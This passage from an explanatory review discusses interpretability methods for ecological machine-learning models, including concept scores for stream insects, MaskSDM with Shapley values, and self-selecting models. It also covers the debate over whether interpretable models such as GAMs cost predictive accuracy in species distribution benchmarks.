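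Suppose the layer has two hidden units, which average 4 and 2 for woodland patches and 1 and 6 for random ones. The difference is (3, −4), so v is (0.6, −0.8). If the presence score at one site rises only with the first unit, the gradient there is (1, 0) and S is 0.6. If the score at a second site rises only with the second unit, S is −0.8. If 85 of 100 images are like the first site and the rest are like the second, woodland scores 0.85.

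The score is the share of images in which a concept raises the presence score, regardless of how much. A concept that raises the presence score very slightly in every image scores 1, while one that raises it a lot in 80% of images scores 0.8. Unlike a response curve, the method also cannot show whether an effect levels off or peaks.

### Stoneflies and caddisflies in farmland

De la Brosse and colleagues flew a drone over five agricultural areas in France in April 2024. It recorded five bands of light, including near-infrared, and measured ground and canopy height with a laser. From these data they cut 653 concept patches, each about 41 metres wide, and 1,450 random ones. The 15 concepts included woodland, wetland, roads and several crops, with 20 to 50 patches each. Trees hide many streams from the air, so the team relied on hand-made maps of the watercourses.

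To record the insects, they set out sticky traps for two weeks. They used 198 traps for training, 38 for deciding when to stop training and the 48 easternmost for testing, although the paper also gives the total as 234. They trained two convolutional networks and a small transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image. The AUCs were 0.88, 0.90 and 0.72 for stoneflies, and 0.79, 0.75 and 0.66 for caddisflies. These are some of the concept scores for the presence of stoneflies:

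| Concept | Custom convolutional network | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Permanent grassland | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Woodland | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Hedgerow | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Temporary grassland | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Streams and ditches | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Ponds and other surface water | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Maize | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

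For 12 of the 15 concepts, all three networks agree on whether the concept favours stoneflies. Woodland is one of the three exceptions, although the paper's text says that all the networks associate it with stoneflies.

Nearly all the scores from the custom network are 0.85 or 0.15, and nearly all those from ResNet-50 are 0.90 or 0.10. This would happen if the gradients in all the images lay along almost the same line, pointing one way in most images and the opposite way in the rest. Every concept would then get one of two scores, depending only on which of the two directions it was closer to. The scores therefore indicate the direction of an effect but give very little information about its strength.

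De la Brosse and colleagues ranked the concepts by comparing them in pairs, using the vector from one concept to the other. Woodland ranked first for stoneflies and wetland for caddisflies, with crops mostly near the bottom. Organic and conventional fields had similar scores, perhaps because both vectors mainly describe how a field differs from a random patch. Comparing the two kinds of field directly removes what they have in common, and organic fields then ranked higher for both insects.

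Roads and buildings appeared to favour caddisflies in both convolutional networks, which the paper presents as a possible new hypothesis. However, in the custom network, roads scored 0.79 for presence and 0.80 for absence, and buildings scored 0.87 for presence and 0.98 for absence. The network computes separate scores for presence and absence, and its prediction depends on the difference between them, so a concept that raises both may not change the prediction.

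The low scores for ponds may reflect a real difference between ponds and streams, because stonefly larvae live mostly in running water. De la Brosse and colleagues suspect instead that the drone's sensors measured water poorly, which would explain why ponds scored low even though stoneflies develop in fresh water.

As a check, the team trained separate networks to recognise some of the concepts. Each of these concepts scored above 0.5 for its own presence, and hedgerows, roads, wetlands and wheat scored at least 0.88. This is good evidence that the method can find a concept in a network trained to recognise it, but it does not show that a network trained on 198 insect traps has learned the same concept.

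They also repeated each calculation 500 times with new random patches and found that every score differed significantly from 0.5. But the traps and trained networks stayed the same, so this test cannot show whether a new survey would give similar scores.

Collinearity affects concepts too. If woodland patches are damper and closer to streams than the random patches, the "woodland" vector includes these differences. An ecologist could reduce this problem by choosing random patches similar to the woodland patches in moisture and distance to water.

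### Describing an embedding in words

Concepts can also help explain embeddings. In *Domain-specific language alignment of multimodal embeddings towards explainable predictions*, Tijūnaitytė, van der Plas and colleagues (2026) turned climate and land cover data into short captions, then trained a small network to place each place's AlphaEarth embedding close to the captions that fit it. An ecologist can then type a description of a habitat and find the places whose embeddings match it best.

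When applied to models of butterflies and birds, the method found associations between species and habitats that had a correlation of 0.44 with known ones. This is promising but too weak for reliable conclusions about individual species. The captions cover only properties for which the researchers had data, so they would not reveal a driver that nobody had mapped.

### Training with hidden inputs

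Other models combine images with ordinary measurements, which raises the question of how much each input contributes. Shapley values can answer it, but filling in the absent inputs with values from other sites can create impossible combinations. *MaskSDM with Shapley values to improve flexibility, robustness, and explainability* describes a network that learns to predict with inputs missing:

1. Convert each input separately into a list of numbers, so that removing the list removes everything the network knows about that input.
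2. In each round of training, pick a random probability between 0 and 1 and hide each input with that probability. Replace its list with a marker that means "missing".
3. Use a transformer to combine the lists and predict which species are present.
4. Correct the network's weights, including the numbers that make up the marker, and repeat.

Because the probability varies, the network practises with almost complete sets of inputs as well as almost empty ones. Its developers trained it on 95,104 vegetation plots from around the world, with 12,738 plant species, 61 measured variables and features from satellite images. They tested it on separate one-degree blocks of land and compared it with four ways of filling gaps, and with separate models that each used only the known inputs. Two of the four fill each gap with the input's mean or median, and the other two take values from other sites. The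 table shows the average AUC for the latter two, MaskSDM and the separate models:

| Known inputs | Values from random sites | Values from similar sites | MaskSDM | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean temperature | 0.610 | 0.701 | 0.812 | 0.822 |
| Coordinates | 0.765 | 0.913 | 0.907 | 0.915 |
| 19 climate variables | 0.850 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| All inputs | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.926 | 0.924 |

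MaskSDM performs nearly as well as the separate models, without the need to train one for every combination of inputs. Its maps were also more similar to those from the separate models than the gap-filling maps were. This gives Shapley values a sounder basis, because calculating them no longer depends on predictions for invented sites.

Correlated inputs still share credit. A network given only the temperature learns how often a species occurs at sites with that temperature, which includes the effects of everything else those sites have in common. The results are therefore a form of conditional Shapley value, which can credit a driver merely because it carries information about another.

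The developers divided the model's accuracy among its inputs. Longitude and latitude ranked highest among individual inputs, with 1.84 and 1.71 AUC points (hundredths of an AUC unit). Longitude carries information about the climate, soil and history of a region, though no plant responds to longitude itself. When the developers calculated values for whole groups of inputs, the 19 climate variables led with 9.31 points, ahead of the coordinates with 8.90. Individual climate variables rank lower because they share credit with one another.

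Hiding inputs is also useful for maps. Using temperature alone, the model predicted that eastern Europe was suitable for kidney vetch, a European wildflower, and that southern Spain was not. Using rainfall alone gave the opposite result. An ecologist predicting the plant's future range could hide the satellite features, because there are no images of future vegetation.

*MIAM* (Zbinden et al., 2026) extends this approach to time series and images. It hides the dominant types of data more often so that the network also learns from the others. It can measure how much individual image regions contribute, but an ecologist would still need to work out which property of a region mattered.

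### Models that select their own inputs

Another option is to build the explanation into the model. *Self-explaining Deep Learning-based Species Distribution Models* (Kellenberger and Jetz, 2026) presents a network that selects a fixed number K of environmental variables for each data point and predicts from those alone. The user chooses K. Unlike ordinary attention, which gives inputs more or less weight, this model either uses a variable or leaves it out. The selections provide an importance score for each variable.

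They tested it on about 830,000 observations of 356 mammal species in North America. The model selected very similar combinations of variables each time they trained it, and the selections varied across the continent in plausible ways. But its importance scores showed only "improvable agreement" with post hoc explanations, which the abstract doesn't quantify.

### When built-in and post hoc explanations disagree

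The two explanations can both be correct even when they disagree in this way. Suppose temperature and rainfall are strongly correlated, and a model that may select only one variable always selects temperature. Rainfall then gets an importance of zero based on selection, but conditional Shapley values could still give it almost half the credit, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9. The selection shows which variable the model used, while the Shapley values also reflect the information rainfall provides about temperature.

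The built-in explanation can also be incomplete. Suppose a model selects soil at wet sites and temperature at dry ones. It never selects rainfall, but rainfall determines which variable it uses and so can change the prediction. A post hoc method that varies rainfall could detect this effect, but rainfall would not appear in a list of selected variables. The same problem can occur in any model whose selection step has access to all the variables. Consistent selections across training runs do not rule it out, because every run could learn the same rule.

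Bent and colleagues warn against trusting an explanation because it makes ecological sense, since an explanation can seem plausible to an expert without being faithful to what the model does. They recommend testing faithfulness by changing the inputs. For example, if the built-in scores rank temperature first and the post hoc scores rank soil first, an ecologist can replace each variable in turn with values from otherwise similar sites and see which replacement changes the predictions more. The model should repeat its selection each time, so that the test includes any effect a variable has on the selection.

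She can also train the model on virtual species with known drivers to see which explanation recovers them more often. If the two explanations agreed on real data, that would be weaker evidence, because both could faithfully describe a model that uses elevation in place of temperature.

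## Whether interpretability costs predictive accuracy

Models that select their own inputs are meant to be readable from the start, so that they need less explaining afterwards. Many ecologists expect such models to predict less well. Ryo and Angelov, in *High accuracy is not enough*, write that accuracy and interpretability typically trade off, with linear models at one extreme and complex machine learning at the other.

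That claim is too vague to test without a definition of "interpretable". It can mean that a model has few parameters, that an ecologist can see each driver's curve, or that the curves match the drivers' real effects. A linear regression with five drivers has only six parameters. A model that adds up five flexible curves may have fifty, but five plots still show everything it does. Either model can get the real effects wrong. In the fire example, every model was a linear regression and equally easy to read, but the model with the correct total effect had an R² of 0.89, while the one that predicted best had 0.97.

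If "interpretable" means that the curves are visible, the cost in accuracy is

cost = accuracy of the best model of any kind − accuracy of the best model with visible curves

where both models face the same test data and the same measure of accuracy. With unlimited data the cost cannot be negative, because models with visible curves are among the models of any kind. With a few hundred plots it can be, because a more flexible model also has more ways to fit noise. Pichler and Hartig attribute the accuracy of machine learning to its flexibility and to the way it adjusts its own complexity to the data. Flexibility pays only if the data contain patterns that the simpler model cannot represent, and enough observations to learn them.

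### Accuracy first or readability first

Breiman, who developed random forests, gave the best-known statement of the trade-off in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works. If a model imitates nature poorly, conclusions drawn from it may be wrong even if they look clear.

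One of Breiman's examples concerns 155 hepatitis patients with 19 recorded variables. Predicting that every patient survives would be wrong for 20.6%. Logistic regression was wrong for 17.4% and a random forest for 12.3%. The regression's coefficients suggested that variables 7 and 11 were important, but a regression using only those two had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. Permutation importance in the forest suggested that variables 12 and 17 were important, and a forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%.

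A model that predicts poorly can thus rank the wrong variables as most important. But the two methods' errors differ by about eight patients, and the regression's simple form doesn't explain all of that difference. A logistic regression with only variable 12 had an error of 15.7%, lower than the regression with all 19 variables. (Breiman picked that variable using the same patients, so the model's error on new patients would probably be higher.) The forest helped him find this simple model, which the usual regression analysis had missed.

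In *A translucent box*, Lucas (2020) applies the same order of work to ecology. Lucas argues that ecologists have used machine learning for prediction rather than understanding, although they can learn about the natural world by examining the models carefully. The paper reviews methods for examining a whole system, a single variable or a single prediction, and demonstrates them on mammal litter sizes. Tests on simulated data give this view qualified support. In the species richness simulation, partial dependence recovered the direction of all three drivers' effects well, but only after Yu and colleagues had removed the spurious variables.

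In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues against starting with a black box. She reasons that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its users may not know where. This objection applies most directly to surrogate models, which try to reproduce a model's predictions. A partial dependence curve is an exact average of those predictions, and Rudin would call it a summary rather than an explanation.

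Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily requires a black box, particularly when the data are a table of meaningful variables. On a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed data set. Interpreting the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these errors improved the predictions considerably.

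Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why simple models might often predict about as well as complex ones. Many different models often have similar accuracy, which Breiman named the Rashomon effect. With 30 candidate variables, for example, there are about 140,000 linear regressions that use five of them, and usually many have errors within 1% of the lowest. Noise makes this more common because it hides the differences between models. Rudin argues that if the set of good models is large, it probably includes some simple ones.

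The argument applies only when responses are noisy and the simple models are flexible enough to approximate complex ones. Rudin counts additive models and carefully optimised decision trees as simple, and suspects that Breiman was thinking only of linear models and of trees built by a quick, approximate search. Species records are noisy, since a plant is often present in one plot but absent from another with the same climate and soil. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks are far more accurate at recognising objects in photographs, where the response is not noisy in this sense.

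The Rashomon effect also limits what we can learn from a readable model. Breiman's equally accurate regressions are all easy to read, but they differ in which variables appear to matter, so choosing one for its simplicity does not ensure that it identifies the right variables.

### Models that add up curves

The main readable alternative to a forest or a deep network is an additive model. For the probability p that a species is present, it has the form

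log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each driver has its own curve f, so n plots show the whole model. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

Additive methods differ in how they build the curves. A generalized additive model (GAM) joins simple pieces into smooth curves and chooses them to minimise

error + Σⱼ λⱼ ∫ fⱼ″(x)² dx

where fⱼ″ measures how sharply curve j bends, and a larger λⱼ forces the curve closer to a straight line. An explainable boosting machine uses small trees instead. Each tree splits on only one driver and corrects a little of the error left by earlier trees. The algorithm goes through the drivers in turn, many times over, and then adds up each driver's trees to get its curve, which has small steps where a GAM's is smooth. A neural additive model gives each driver a small neural network of its own, trains all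 the networks together and adds up their outputs.

All three leave out interactions in their basic form. In the earlier example with 18 species on warm, wet plots and 10 everywhere else, the best additive model explains only two thirds of the variation, however flexible its curves. An analyst can add a surface f₁₂(x₁, x₂) for a pair of drivers, and explainable boosting machines can search for the most useful pairs. A few surfaces are still readable, but one for every pair of drivers would not be, and the model would still miss effects that involve three drivers at once.

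The formula adds effects in log-odds, not in probability. If warmth adds 1 to the log-odds, it raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.05 only to 0.13. The effect on probability therefore depends on the other drivers even in a model without interactions.

An ecologist who can read a model's curves directly does not need to approximate the model. If the drivers are collinear, however, she still needs sites where they do not vary together to separate their effects.

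### Tests in familiar territory

Ecologists have compared species distribution models on a large scale since 2006, when a working group tested 16 algorithms. The algorithms learned from records of where people had found a species, then predicted the results of separate surveys that also recorded absences. *Presence-only and Presence-absence Data for Comparing Species Distribution Modeling Methods* (Elith et al.) describes the data. *Predictive performance of presence-only species distribution models* (Valavi, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues, 2022) reports a new benchmark on the same data. *A Niche in the Machine* (Dinnage and Warren) summarises the benchmark's result as a performance ceiling, because the best methods reached similar accuracy although they worked in different ways.

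Dinnage and Warren tried to break through this ceiling with TabPFN, a neural network that its developers had trained on millions of artificial data sets. It takes a species' training data as input and makes predictions without further training. They also fine-tuned it on about 141 of the benchmark's 226 species. The table shows average AUCs. For the last column, they removed every training site within 10 km of a test site:

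| Method | Ordinary test, 226 species | With a 10 km gap, 185 species |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, fine-tuned for each test | 0.762 | 0.699 |
| MaxNet | 0.732 | 0.683 |
| Random forest | 0.727 | 0.678 |
| Boosted regression trees | 0.724 | 0.680 |
| GAM | 0.717 | 0.656 |

In the ordinary test, the random forest beat the GAM by only 0.010. MaxNet, a penalised regression that uses many transformed versions of each driver, beat both. The fine-tuned network did best, but it scored only 0.720 with default settings and no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning used survey results for other species in the benchmark, which the other methods did not use, so some of the network's lead may come from extra data rather than its complexity.

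Arens, van Tiel and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran a much larger comparison, with 5,771 plant species from around the world. The models learned from a collection of 90 million public records and predicted which species were present in 42,268 surveyed locations. The deep network predicted all the species at once, while the other methods used a separate model for each. These are the average AUCs, including those for the species with the least and the most complete records:

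| Model | All species | Rarely recorded, in poorly sampled ranges | Often recorded, in well-sampled ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.859 | 0.866 | 0.850 |
| Deep network, adapted | 0.858 | 0.865 | 0.849 |
| Boosted regression trees | 0.852 | 0.855 | 0.846 |
| MaxEnt | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.838 |
| Generalized linear model | 0.840 | 0.845 | 0.832 |
| GAM | 0.838 | 0.839 | 0.834 |
| Deep network, baseline | 0.833 | 0.823 | 0.838 |

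The random forest beat the GAM by 0.021 overall and by 0.027 for the species with the poorest records, so choosing a more readable model does seem to reduce accuracy here. Arens and colleagues suggest that the GAM and the generalized linear model have limited ability to capture complex non-linear relationships. But the GAM allows more flexible curves than the generalized linear model and still scored slightly lower, so missing interactions may be a better explanation than missing curvature.

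The deep network performed as well as the forest only after several changes. The most important was to the background points, the locations that the models use in place of absences. Choosing places where people had recorded other species, instead of random places, raised the network's AUC from 0.801 to 0.855, an increase more than twice the gap between the forest and the GAM. Making the network larger and more elaborate added at most 0.005 to the AUC.

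Neither benchmark included explainable boosting machines or neural additive models, so their results for additive models come only from GAMs. The one-layer version of ScIReN, which also adds up curves, was almost as accurate on real soil carbon data as a hybrid that used an ordinary network.

Because AUC ignores the size of the differences between predictions, Dinnage and Warren also regressed observed presences on each model's predicted log-odds. A slope of 1 means the predicted differences between sites are the right size. The average slope was 0.92 for boosted trees, 0.74 for the random forest, 0.44 for the GAM and 0.39 for MaxNet. With a slope of 0.44, sites that the model puts 1 unit of log-odds apart differ by only 0.44. Dinnage and Warren describe slopes below 1 as under-predicting the differences, but the regression implies that these models over-predict them. The GAM's curves, though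 easy to see, therefore probably exaggerated the drivers' effects.

### Tests in new places

If an analyst picks test plots at random, most have a similar training plot nearby, so a model that has memorised local peculiarities can still score well. Roberts et al. (2017) call for validation methods that account for such dependence between observations.

Wenger and Olden (2012), in *Assessing transferability of ecological models*, showed how much the choice of test can matter. They modelled brook trout and brown trout in the western United States, and tested each method first on randomly chosen sites and then on whole geographic bands left out of training. Methods Blog's *Why Simpler Models are Better* (2012) reports that random forests did best on the random sites, followed by neural networks, while a regression with linear and quadratic terms came last. But the regression did best on the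 geographic bands.

The post also shows the random forest's curve for brook trout and air temperature, which looks too complicated to be believable. One reader replied that both curves could be wrong, and the post's author agreed that quadratic curves are generally too stiff. The post's title is less specific than Wenger and Olden's conclusion, which was that random forests and neural networks transferred poorly unless the analyst constrained their complexity.

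Studies with many more species do not support a general rule that simple models transfer better. Valavi, Elith and colleagues (2023) state the opposite finding in their title, *Flexible species distribution modelling methods perform well on spatially separated testing data*. With Dinnage and Warren's 10 km gap, the random forest's lead over the GAM grew from 0.010 to 0.022. The GAM's average calibration slope also fell to −3.3, although a few extreme species could produce such an average. However, a 10 km gap is a mild test because sites on either side may have much the same climate.

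Models are harder to apply on another continent than where they were fitted. Nguyen and Leung (2022) fitted GAMs and MaxEnt models to 647 land species in their native ranges, then predicted where the same species had become invasive. Both methods did well in the native ranges, but their average AUC in the invaded ranges was about 0.7. A model whose response curves are easy to read can therefore still predict less well in a new region.

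Which method predicts more accurately beyond the training data can depend on the shape each model assumes there. Suppose the log-odds of finding a trout are 1 − 0.05(T − 18)², where T is the water temperature in °C, and the warmest training site is at 25 °C. The true probability there is 0.19. At 30 °C it is only 0.002, and a quadratic logistic regression fitted to enough data would predict this correctly. A random forest cannot continue the decline, so it would still predict about 0.19. If the true probability instead levelled off above 25 °C, the forest would be right and the regression wrong. The regression's advantage comes from a correct assumption about the trout. An ecologist can sometimes build the same kind of assumption into a complex model, for example by preventing its predictions from increasing with temperature beyond a certain point.

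### When the gap matters for a decision

An AUC of 0.859 instead of 0.838 means that the model scores the occupied site higher in 21 more of every 1,000 pairs of one occupied and one empty site. Suppose a botanist looking for a rare plant can search only the tenth of a region with the highest predictions. If the scores of occupied and empty cells follow two bell curves of equal width, that tenth would contain about 59% of the occupied cells with the better model and 55% with the other. If she only needs a search map, she has little reason to choose the less accurate model.

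The region an ecologist studies may affect predictive accuracy more than the method she uses. Dinnage and Warren's fine-tuned network had an average AUC of about 0.83 in South Africa, but no more than 0.66 in Canada. In most of their comparisons, results differed more between regions than between methods. They suggest that finding out what makes some regions difficult could improve predictions more than developing new methods.

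Models with similar scores can also lead to different decisions. For the holly oak, a Mediterranean tree, Arens and colleagues found that the random forest and the deep network had similar AUCs and produced broadly similar maps. But the random forest gave a stronger signal than the network in Algeria and Turkey, where there are very few records of the tree. An agency choosing where to survey or protect the tree there would need new field data to decide between the maps.

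A manager who wants to know what more frequent burning would do to a reserve has a different goal from the botanist. In the fire example, she would have to leave shrubs and butterflies out of both a neural network and a regression, so she would lose accuracy because of her question, not because her model is interpretable. Pichler and Hartig's simulations also showed that the settings that predict best can differ from those that estimate effects best.

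A trade-off between interpretability and accuracy remains when the inputs are images. The meaning of a pixel depends on its neighbours, so a model that adds up one curve per pixel could not recognise a woodland. The trade-off can also arise when a readable formula is too rigid, which may be why replacing FINN's growth equation with a network improved its growth predictions so much.

When the drivers are in an ordinary table, an ecologist can use her own data to estimate how much accuracy she would lose by using an interpretable model. She can train a GAM and a random forest on the same plots, then test both on the same blocks of land kept out of training. If they are about equally accurate, she loses little by using the GAM. If the forest is clearly better, she can use the H-statistic to look for interactions the GAM lacks, add a surface for the strongest pair, and repeat the test on new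 blocks.
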